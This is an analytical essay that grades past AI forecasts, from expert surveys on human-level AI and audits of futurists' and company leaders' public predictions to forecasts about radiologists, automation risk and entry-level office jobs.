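The 2023 survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways and got different answers. One group was asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer was in 20 years, or 2043. The other group was asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the median was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years, or 2063. After curve-fitting and averaging, the two versions give dates of 2040 and 2057, and the published date of 2047 combines them with equal weight. Perhaps people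 who see "10, 20 and 40 years" take those numbers as a hint about the sensible range. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, but they point out that even the later date, 34 years ahead, was sooner than the 2022 survey's combined forecast, which was 37 years ahead, so the wording doesn't explain the drop between the two surveys.

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is larger still, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Respondents first had to consider four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and then one of their own choice that would be among the last to be automated. Only in the HLMI question were they told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. While testing the questions, the survey team also got the impression that some people thought of physical work when they read "occupations"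 but not when they read "tasks".

Even specialists mix up the definitions of HLMI. In comparing the two 2023 dates, Sarma and colleagues describe it as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, which is Müller and Bostrom's definition. The 2023 survey used a much stricter one, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

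Adamczewski's main change was to treat HLMI and full automation as two versions of one question and combine the answers into a single curve. He also took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, and fitted curves that pass through all three of a person's points.

| 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
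| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The original method gives 2110 for full automation in his table, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The combined curve reaches 50% in 2073, 26 years later than the 2047 date that most people quote. It also implies less uncertainty, with 55 years between its 20% and 80% dates, compared with 79 for HLMI. The range is narrower because the curve uses the median, which ignores how far the extreme answers are from the rest. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities.

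Combining the two questions makes sense if both are about the same event, as their definitions suggest. If respondents pictured different things, the combined date of 2073 isn't an answer to either question. In either case, 2073 summarizes what researchers said in 2023 better than 2047 alone, though it isn't necessarily a better forecast. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has had far more publicity than the other, and anyone who quotes only 2047 is picking the earlier of two answers from the same population.

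His other recommendation, to report the spread of opinion instead of a single date, is easier to accept. A quarter of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### What an unpaid guess can show

A large survey can measure a field's average opinion precisely. The 2023 round had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 round, so the uncertainty around its average curve was smaller, but individual researchers disagreed as widely as before. Grace and colleagues warn readers not to mistake the narrower uncertainty band for growing agreement. The questions have stayed almost identical since 2016, so comparing rounds can also reveal when opinion shifts, as it did in 2023.

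The survey can't show whether particular people changed their minds, because each round draws a new sample. Nobody can identify the respondents who were right in 2016 and see what they think now, as the Forecasting Research Institute plans to do with LEAP's panellists. The $50 payment rewards respondents for finishing the survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes in 2023. Some respondents were evidently careless or confused. Grace and colleagues removed answers from 206 people who said a milestone was less likely by a later date than by an earlier one.

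The answers are also private, which removes one motive for herding, since nobody can be publicly embarrassed by an unusual date. Earlier results could still influence respondents, because the invitation emails linked to them. Researchers also seem to overestimate how much they agree. In 2023, 44% said that their view on the timing of HLMI differed "not much" from that of a typical AI researcher, and only 10% said it differed "a lot". Yet when asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 4% to 75%.

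### Milestones that can be checked

The milestones are the best test of accuracy, although deciding whether one has been reached takes some judgement. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. A demonstration therefore shows that a task is feasible, perhaps some time after it became so, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody tried.

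The table's forecasts from the 2016 survey come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), and those from the 2023 survey come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues.

| Round | Milestone | 50% date | What happened | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About right |
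| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not reached by 2022, when a leading robot managed 30 to 40 garments an hour | Too early |
| 2016 | Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, seeing only the screen | 2022 | Not reached by 2022; AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but took data directly from the game | Too early |
| 2016 | Write simple Python algorithms, such as quicksort | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 | 3 years too late |
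| 2016 | Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–23 | 3 to 4 years too late |
| 2016 | Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 | 25 years too late |
| 2023 | Prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2045 | Mostly reached in 2026 | About 19 years too late |
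| 2023 | Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not yet | Still open |

Of the three 2016 forecasts that fell due by 2022, one was about right and two were too early, so they don't show a tendency to underestimate AI. The forecasts that were much too late were all for milestones with distant dates, and a forecast for 2050 can't yet have been too early. A fair count of the whole list will have to wait until the 2040s, but the Putnam forecast was too late whatever happens by then.

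The errors also differ by subject. Researchers expected too much from AI that does laundry or plays StarCraft, and too little from AI that works with text, code and mathematics. The StarCraft result is weak evidence of an overestimate, because DeepMind, which built AlphaStar, moved on to other work after 2019. The laundry result is better evidence, because several robotics labs were working on the task.

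Respondents in later rounds seem to have noticed some of the delays. Of the 18 tasks for which Grace and colleagues report a comparison with 2016, forecasts for 15 had moved later and three had moved earlier. On the Putnam competition, later respondents correctly moved their forecast earlier, but in 2023 they still expected AI to match the best students within ten years, which was up to eight years too late. The 2022 round would score about as well as the 2023 round, because its dates for the tasks they shared were only a year later on average.

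The theorem milestone is the hardest to score. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, far ahead of the 2045 forecast. But the survey's wording also requires AI to work without help and to come up with the theorems itself, so solving problems posed by other people isn't enough. Even if AI took several more years to meet these conditions, the forecast would still be more than a decade too late.

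Researchers were most wrong about the hardest mathematics. In the 2023 round, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2050 AI could solve one of a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, without further human input. In December 2024, respondents put the 50% date at about 2054, even though their date for HLMI had moved five years earlier, to 2042. It would be odd for machines to do every task better than people and then need 12 more years to solve one of these problems, though not impossible, since human mathematicians had been stuck on them for decades. Different random groups answer each question, so few respondents would have had a chance to notice the tension.

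OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered the survey and about 28 years before the date by which they had put the chance at 50%. If the yearly chance were constant, a 50% chance within 30 years would imply about a 4% chance within the first 21 months.

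## Audits of predictions made in public

Company leaders, futurists and critics seldom take part in forecasting tournaments or surveys, but they make predictions in books, interviews and social media posts that anyone can check later. An auditor collects these predictions, makes the vague ones specific enough to check, judges each one, and compares the results with a benchmark, such as other people's records. A different choice at any of these steps can change whether a record looks good or bad.

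### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 indicated when human-level AI would arrive, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone had given a range, and the named year if someone had given a year by which the chance was 50%. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgement, because they could mean a range or an end date.

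Armstrong and Sotala also tried to get testable claims out of philosophy. John Lucas had argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a formal system can't recognise the truth of a certain kind of statement about itself. Armstrong and Sotala suggested replacing this with the claim that self-reference will cause problems that programmers of advanced AI will have to deal with. The new claim is easier to check and more likely to be true, but it isn't what Lucas said. They warned that auditors can use such rewriting to strengthen arguments they like or weaken ones they dislike.

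The 95 dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years were common. Dates 16 to 25 years ahead were the most popular, at 36% of the total. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes a predictor's work sound important but won't embarrass them during their career. Another popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. It fit the data poorly, since only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test it fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

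Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet when they concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had taken to mark experts recorded how each person had arrived at a date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who each appeared more than once, had counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions, 54% of those from AGI researchers were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither researchers nor futurists, though these groups were small.

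Even with the right labels, the database contains only people who chose to speak publicly. AI Impacts compared a cleaned version with 65 predictions, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, with surveys of similar people. The public statements gave dates about a decade earlier, though roughly half the surveys showed little difference. Among AI researchers, the median was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in one survey. The real gap may be larger, because someone who says "AI will exist by 2060" may expect it much sooner. People who expect AI soon have more reason to say so publicly, so an audit of public statements will tend to find more overestimates of the pace of AI than a survey of the same profession would.

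### One futurist, four scores

A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examines five well-known cases closely instead of counting many. One is Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail.

Kurzweil has claimed that 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%, came true. As an independent check, Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to grade 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". In a group of nine people, 42% of verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", compared with 30% in a group recruited through a volunteering website. Dan Luu, a programmer who has reviewed many futurists' records, graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited in support of the 86% figure, and found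 7% accurate.

Counting rules explain some of the difference. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer graded this as two predictions, the first false and the second true, for a score of 50%. A grader who treated it as a single prediction would probably have marked it false. One reader of the results also thought that Kurzweil called things "typical" when they were only common. More than a tenth of the predictions could not be judged true or false.

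Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific. But nobody can calculate the chance rate for statements this varied. It would be better to compare the predictions with what other informed people expected in 1999.

Luu blames many of the misses on Kurzweil's habit of assuming that growth would speed up and rounding figures up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. According to Luu, it rose by about 0.3 years annually worldwide, mostly because poorer countries were catching up, and by 0.2 in the United States.

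### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reached a more favorable verdict on long-range prediction in 2022. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. To test their claim, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their stories, so choosing them didn't select for people whose predictions had been right.

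Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction. Karnofsky's hit rates cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and exclude ambiguous results. The third column below shows the rates if those results count as wrong. "Difficult" predictions are those Arb judged to have gone well beyond the trends or conventional wisdom of their time.

| Writer | Right, leaving out ambiguous results | Right, counting ambiguous results as wrong | Right on difficult predictions |
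|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and wrongly predicted that land vehicles would increasingly hover. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were trivial, such as that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky calls the three writers mediocre as a group but not hopeless. He argues that they were mostly guessing off the cuff, so people who study AI carefully should do better.

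Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, several of whom had made predictions too vague or too distant to grade. Of those Luu could score, the best was right 10% of the time and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu also explains that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right can look good by showing audiences only the 20.

The two audits cover different people under different rules, so both could be accurate. Karnofsky asked whether long-range prediction is hopeless, and scores of 40–50% on hard questions suggest that it isn't. Luu looked for habits that work and found that the better predictors knew their subjects in depth and criticised their own mistakes. One of them was Steve Yegge, a software engineer whose nine predictions from 2004 scored 50% as written, or about 80–90% with credit for getting the direction right. But Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone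 who had been right, which biased the comparison in his favour.

A perfect score can also be uninformative. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the safe side when someone else makes an extreme claim. That strategy is a good way to win bets, but it would never give early warning of a big change.

### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario gives dates for many things at once, so auditors can check it in more detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project calculates the pace of events by dividing the time a change takes in the scenario by the time it takes in reality. If a quantity reaches a given level after six months in the scenario but nine in reality, the pace is 6/9, or 0.67. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule.

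The project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in its scenario. It sorted 15 numerical predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, where events had mostly kept up with the scenario. The project considers computing power a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do, so it didn't want that category to dominate. That choice made the project's own scenario look less accurate, which is a reason to trust the choice.

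Individual results varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The project also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the project had overestimated the speedup at the start of 2025.

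The time-horizon result depends on which version of the forecast the grader uses. METR's measure at 80% reliability was growing 1.04 times as fast as a typical scenario-consistent path from the project's April 2025 model. But the graph published with the scenario contained an error and showed a faster path, and METR's measure was growing only 0.66 times as fast as that. An audit of public claims should use 0.66, because readers saw that forecast, while a test of the model itself should use 1.04. The project says its newer model would have given a figure in between.

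In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the period would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

By mid-2026 the project's estimate of the pace had risen to 70–90%. The same simple arithmetic, without the allowance for slower growth, would put the start of the period between March and October 2027. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, even though it predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario described the course of events its writers considered most likely, and their median dates were later.

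The project also graded the scenario's descriptions and judged most of them on schedule. The scenario correctly predicted that AI agents for personal tasks would struggle to find users while coding agents spread quickly. It expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most. Some successes were easy to achieve. The project concedes that its account of how companies train models was already true at publication. One reader pointed out that the scenario said companies would update their models "frequently" without defining the word, which makes the prediction hard to prove wrong.

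In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a scenario called *What 2026 looks like*. On the *AI 2027* website, he and his co-writers admit that it got many things wrong, but credit it with foreseeing AI that reasons step by step, heavier use of computing power when models answer questions, broad export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. These predictions were not obvious, since Kokotajlo made them more than a year before ChatGPT came out. But four successes picked out afterwards can't give a hit rate, which would require a list of every claim in the scenario, including the ones that failed.

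### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

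Todd's own record was mixed. In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused it of repeating company hype. About three of its informal projections for the end of 2026 were on track, and three or four were too slow. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts for the LEAP panel stayed within Todd's stated range, and two were far too low. Todd forecast a score of 23% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, well above most of the panel, but the score reached 53% a year early.

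Todd hedged between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again. In mathematics, Todd also expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. Todd says the mistakes about trends were fixed by the end of 2025 and that later forecasts were more accurate.

Progress was unusually fast during those 18 months, which favours anyone who tends to expect fast progress. In a slower period, the same tendency could have put company leaders at the bottom of the ranking. Todd also judged the leaders on a general impression, whereas the panel's forecasts had numbers and deadlines, so the claim about leaders needs to be tested on specific statements.

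### Leaders and sceptics under the same rules

Two collections provide dated statements. Jessica Taylor grades a selection of AI predictions every year, most recently in *2025 in AI predictions*. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. The table uses each speaker's own words and deadline and applies the same test to leaders and critics.

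| Speaker | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | World-class AI mathematicians are likely within a year | Mid-2026 | Right, or a few months early |
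| Gary Marcus, critic | No AI will solve more than four tasks from an agreed list | End of 2025 | Right |
| Gary Marcus | Schmidt's forecast about mathematics is "pure fantasy" | None | Wrong |

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), another public ledger, puts AI's share of production code at 27–41% by spring 2026, so the prediction was far off for the industry as a whole. The share was probably much higher inside AI companies. Taylor marks the prediction false and adds that the number of lines is the wrong measure anyway. Under Todd's rule of thumb, AI should have reached 90% by September 2026 at the latest, which looks wrong for the industry but may be right for a few companies.

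Musk became more confident after setting an early date. In 2024 he said AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive that year or, if not, in 2026 "for sure". Taylor calls the 2024 prediction mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade.

According to the AI Forecast Ledger, Altman's forecast failed. But the AI Futures Project found that coding agents were already changing programmers' work in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September. Altman was right if "joined the workforce" includes coding agents that programmers delegate work to, but wrong if it means agents doing whole jobs, although he had said only that it "may" happen.

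Marcus, a cognitive scientist, predicted well on the tasks, which came from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor thought AI could perhaps manage one of them by the deadline. Marcus's rejection of Schmidt's forecast held up much worse. Todd dates that forecast to July 2025, and OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months later. Schmidt's one-year window had arguably closed by then, but his forecast was much closer to events than Marcus's rejection of it.

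These few statements fit Todd's claim that company leaders tend to expect too much, but some were off by more than "slightly". Marcus was right about what AI wouldn't be able to do within a year but wrong about how soon it could do advanced mathematics. His next forecast in Taylor's list, that household robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026, can be checked at the end of the year.

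Sceptics rarely make dated predictions, because the claim that AI lacks some essential ingredient can be made without a date. Brooks is an exception. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel with dates running to 2050, and a year later he began grading them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). By contrast, the AI Forecast Ledger still lists Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away as pending. If a ledger began with short-term predictions, many of the leaders' statements would be settled before most of the sceptics' could be.

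### Why the tallies disagree

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its writers grade a year later. The predictions' record looks much better than the other two.

| Tally | How the statements were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Its writers' own predictions, 2018–2025 | 33 hits, 13 partial hits, 23 misses |
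| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" public predictions | 1 hit, 4 misses, 6 still open |
| Taylor | Notable predictions about 2025 | 1 correct, 1 partly correct, 10 wrong or mostly wrong |

The hit rate depends heavily on how graders treat partial hits. The State of AI Report's hit rate is 48% if partial hits get no credit, 57% with half credit and 67% with full credit. For the 2025 predictions alone (two hits, five partial hits and three misses), it ranges from 20% to 70%.

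Some predictions counted as full hits were also graded generously, as the list in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) shows. In 2021 the report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best system's accuracy with a tenth of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model credited with fulfilling the prediction had about a fifth of the parameters and was more than a percentage point less accurate.

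Other hits were easy, although the writers say that most of their predictions concern unlikely events. One was that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019; the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. Another was that rivals would not weaken Nvidia's market position. Some misses were right but early. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

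The writers did better on companies' products and behaviour (75% with half credit) and on research (63%) than on investment and geopolitics (both 38%). A reader interested mainly in the report's predictions about takeovers should expect much lower accuracy than the overall figure.

The AI Forecast Ledger's one hit in five is weak evidence by itself. If the most outspoken predictors were right 48% of the time, like the State of AI Report's writers, they would have about a 21% chance of getting at most one of five right. All five settled predictions had deadlines in 2025 or earlier, while the open ones run into the 2030s, so the ledger has settled the predictions with the shortest timelines first. Its hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which most tournament forecasters had thought very unlikely.

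The ledger's grades also depend on how it words a forecast. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The ledger graded this by whether the number of radiologists fell, which tests a forecast about jobs but not Hinton's claim about how well AI could read scans.

The AI Prophecy Index covers only three people, all of whom expected AI to have very large effects, and an AI helps write its verdicts. Its grading can be loose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that big technology companies would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The index counts this as confirmed based on the combined revenue of three cloud-computing businesses, which sell much besides AI. It also counts as a correct prediction one forecaster's statement that no AI company had promised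 a fixed share of its resources to safety work, although that statement was about the present.

The verdict on a forecast depends partly on who grades it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, answered AI Digest's survey for 2025 and then reviewed the results. Cotra judged that the benchmark forecasts were mostly too high and that the revenue forecast, $17 billion against a result of about $30.5 billion, "completely bombed". The journalist Dylan Matthews, a former sceptic of worries about AI, called the same forecasts "very, very accurate" in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* (2026). Cotra compared the forecasts with the results, while Matthews also compared them with how little most people, including himself, had expected from AI.

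Forecasts that change are also harder to grade. In January 2026 Cotra's median for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after new models came out, Cotra raised it to more than 100 hours, and the AI Prophecy Index tracks the later figure. Grading only the last version favors people who keep up with the news, but grading only the first gives them no credit for learning from it. An audit can avoid both problems by scoring every version for the time it stood, as Metaculus does.

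Taylor's and Todd's audits cover overlapping periods but found errors in opposite directions. Of the ten predictions that Taylor marked wrong or mostly wrong, nine overestimated progress, and the tenth was Taylor's own underestimate of language models. Todd found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Taylor suggests that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive, whereas the superforecasters and researchers in Todd's audit mostly answered questions chosen by others. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in older predictions, with public statements giving earlier dates than surveys.

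Marking predictions only as right or wrong also hides how wrong they were. In 2024 the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked this false, and its Brier score is 0.36, but OpenAI published its solution only about nine months after the deadline. The surveyed researchers' date, about 2054, is decades after the solution, yet an auditor who waits for deadlines would still list their forecast as open.

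## Predictions about jobs, the economy and misuse

Since 2021, forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. The best-known predictions about its effects on work and politics have more often been too high, or too early. But famous predictions are a poor sample of all forecasts. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. AI Digest's respondents underestimated company revenue and overestimated public concern. Whether forecasts were too high or too low therefore depends on the effect and on who was forecasting.

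### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most, a deadline that passed in 2026.

Hinton's 2016 advice against training radiologists was wrong. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade. Employers had 7,469 openings in May 2026, and a fifth of those had been open for more than 60 days. Training takes five or six years, so a doctor who began in 2016 despite Hinton's advice would have finished during a shortage.

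Hinton's claim about ability is harder to grade. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the model CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 2017. But most such models look for a single condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans they weren't trained on. His prediction came true early on narrow tests but not in ordinary hospital work. In 2025 he said he had been talking only about image analysis.

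Even with that clarification, the advice was mistaken, because reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. One reader objected that the study had counted meals, teaching and hands-on procedures, so the share for a typical radiologist is probably higher. Doctors also order more scans when scans get quicker. After Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27% more productive on X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. According to Works in Progress, no radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch to digital, and the number of scans per insured American patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

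Suppose AI halves the time needed to read a scan, and reading takes 36% of a radiologist's day. Each case then needs 18% less work. If the number of cases rises by 25%, as it did between 2018 and early 2025, and the other tasks rise in proportion, the total workload increases by 2.5%. Hospitals would need slightly more radiologists, despite the faster reading.

Rules and insurance also slowed the change. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. In 2016, forecasting radiologists' jobs required knowing about all this, unlike forecasting how accurately software would read chest X-rays.

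### The 47% that nobody forecast

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. They were estimating which jobs computers might become technically able to do, perhaps within a decade or two, and explicitly didn't try to predict how many jobs companies would automate. Newspapers often reported the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within 20 years.

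Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. A statistical model learned which features went with each label, such as how much originality, dexterity or persuasion the work needed, and then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Their 47% figure is the share of US workers in occupations that scored above 70%, so it includes every worker in an occupation at 71% and none in an occupation at 69%. In 2016 a study for the OECD by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers do, instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and put the US share at 9%.

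American employment has grown since 2013, which refutes the headlines but not the 47% estimate, which was about what machines would be able to do. McCrory (2026) writes in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that AI doesn't systematically handle all the tasks of any single job. McCrory, who is Anthropic's head of economics, was describing how people use AI, so some jobs may already be automatable even though nobody has automated them. Still, 47% looks high after 13 years, though the second decade of the forecast doesn't end until 2033.

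### Entry-level office jobs

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Because "could" doesn't give a probability, nobody will be able to calculate a Brier score for the forecast, even after May 2030.

Amodei's later statements have varied. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, he called AI a general substitute for human labour in January 2026. In May he stressed that automating 90% of a job could let people do far more of the remaining 10%. By June he was suggesting that lasting job losses might be built into the technology.

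Unemployment has so far fallen instead, from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. That left 6.9 million people unemployed, and reaching 10% would take roughly another 10 million. The rate slightly understates the weakness of the labour market because people who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that 178,000 people left the workforce that month, but counting all of them as unemployed would raise the rate only to 4.1%.

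The part about entry-level jobs has more support. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used ADP payroll records to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI can help with, a measure called exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from 15% a year earlier. Roughly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than job losses in the most exposed ones. The losses came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from laying off more of them. Experienced workers showed no similar gap.

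Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or control for rising interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that their co-author Chandar had found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a government household survey. Another difficulty, according to that review, is that the most exposed jobs also tend to be sensitive to the state of the economy.

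The most quoted figure of late 2026 is that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US calculated it. In *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), they said that AI may not fully explain the shortfall, because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

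The number of "missing" jobs is measured against an assumed trend, so it also depends on which years define normal growth. Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's own chief economist, had earlier extended the 2015–19 trend of 1.9% a year in *Three Million Missing Jobs* and found a shortfall of about 3 million. The two estimates seem to cover slightly different groups of jobs, but the choice of baseline probably explains much of the difference.

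The timing of the decline in office jobs is another reason to doubt that AI explains all of it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies can't have reorganised around ChatGPT that quickly, so something else must have started the decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar objection in its title. AI could still have kept the decline going after the other causes faded.

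Job losses are clearer in narrower data. *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* (Boesler) covers 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics identified in 2024 as likely to be affected by AI. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with health care, employment in these occupations fell by 1.6% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%. The Bureau named the occupations beforehand, so they were not chosen because they had shrunk.

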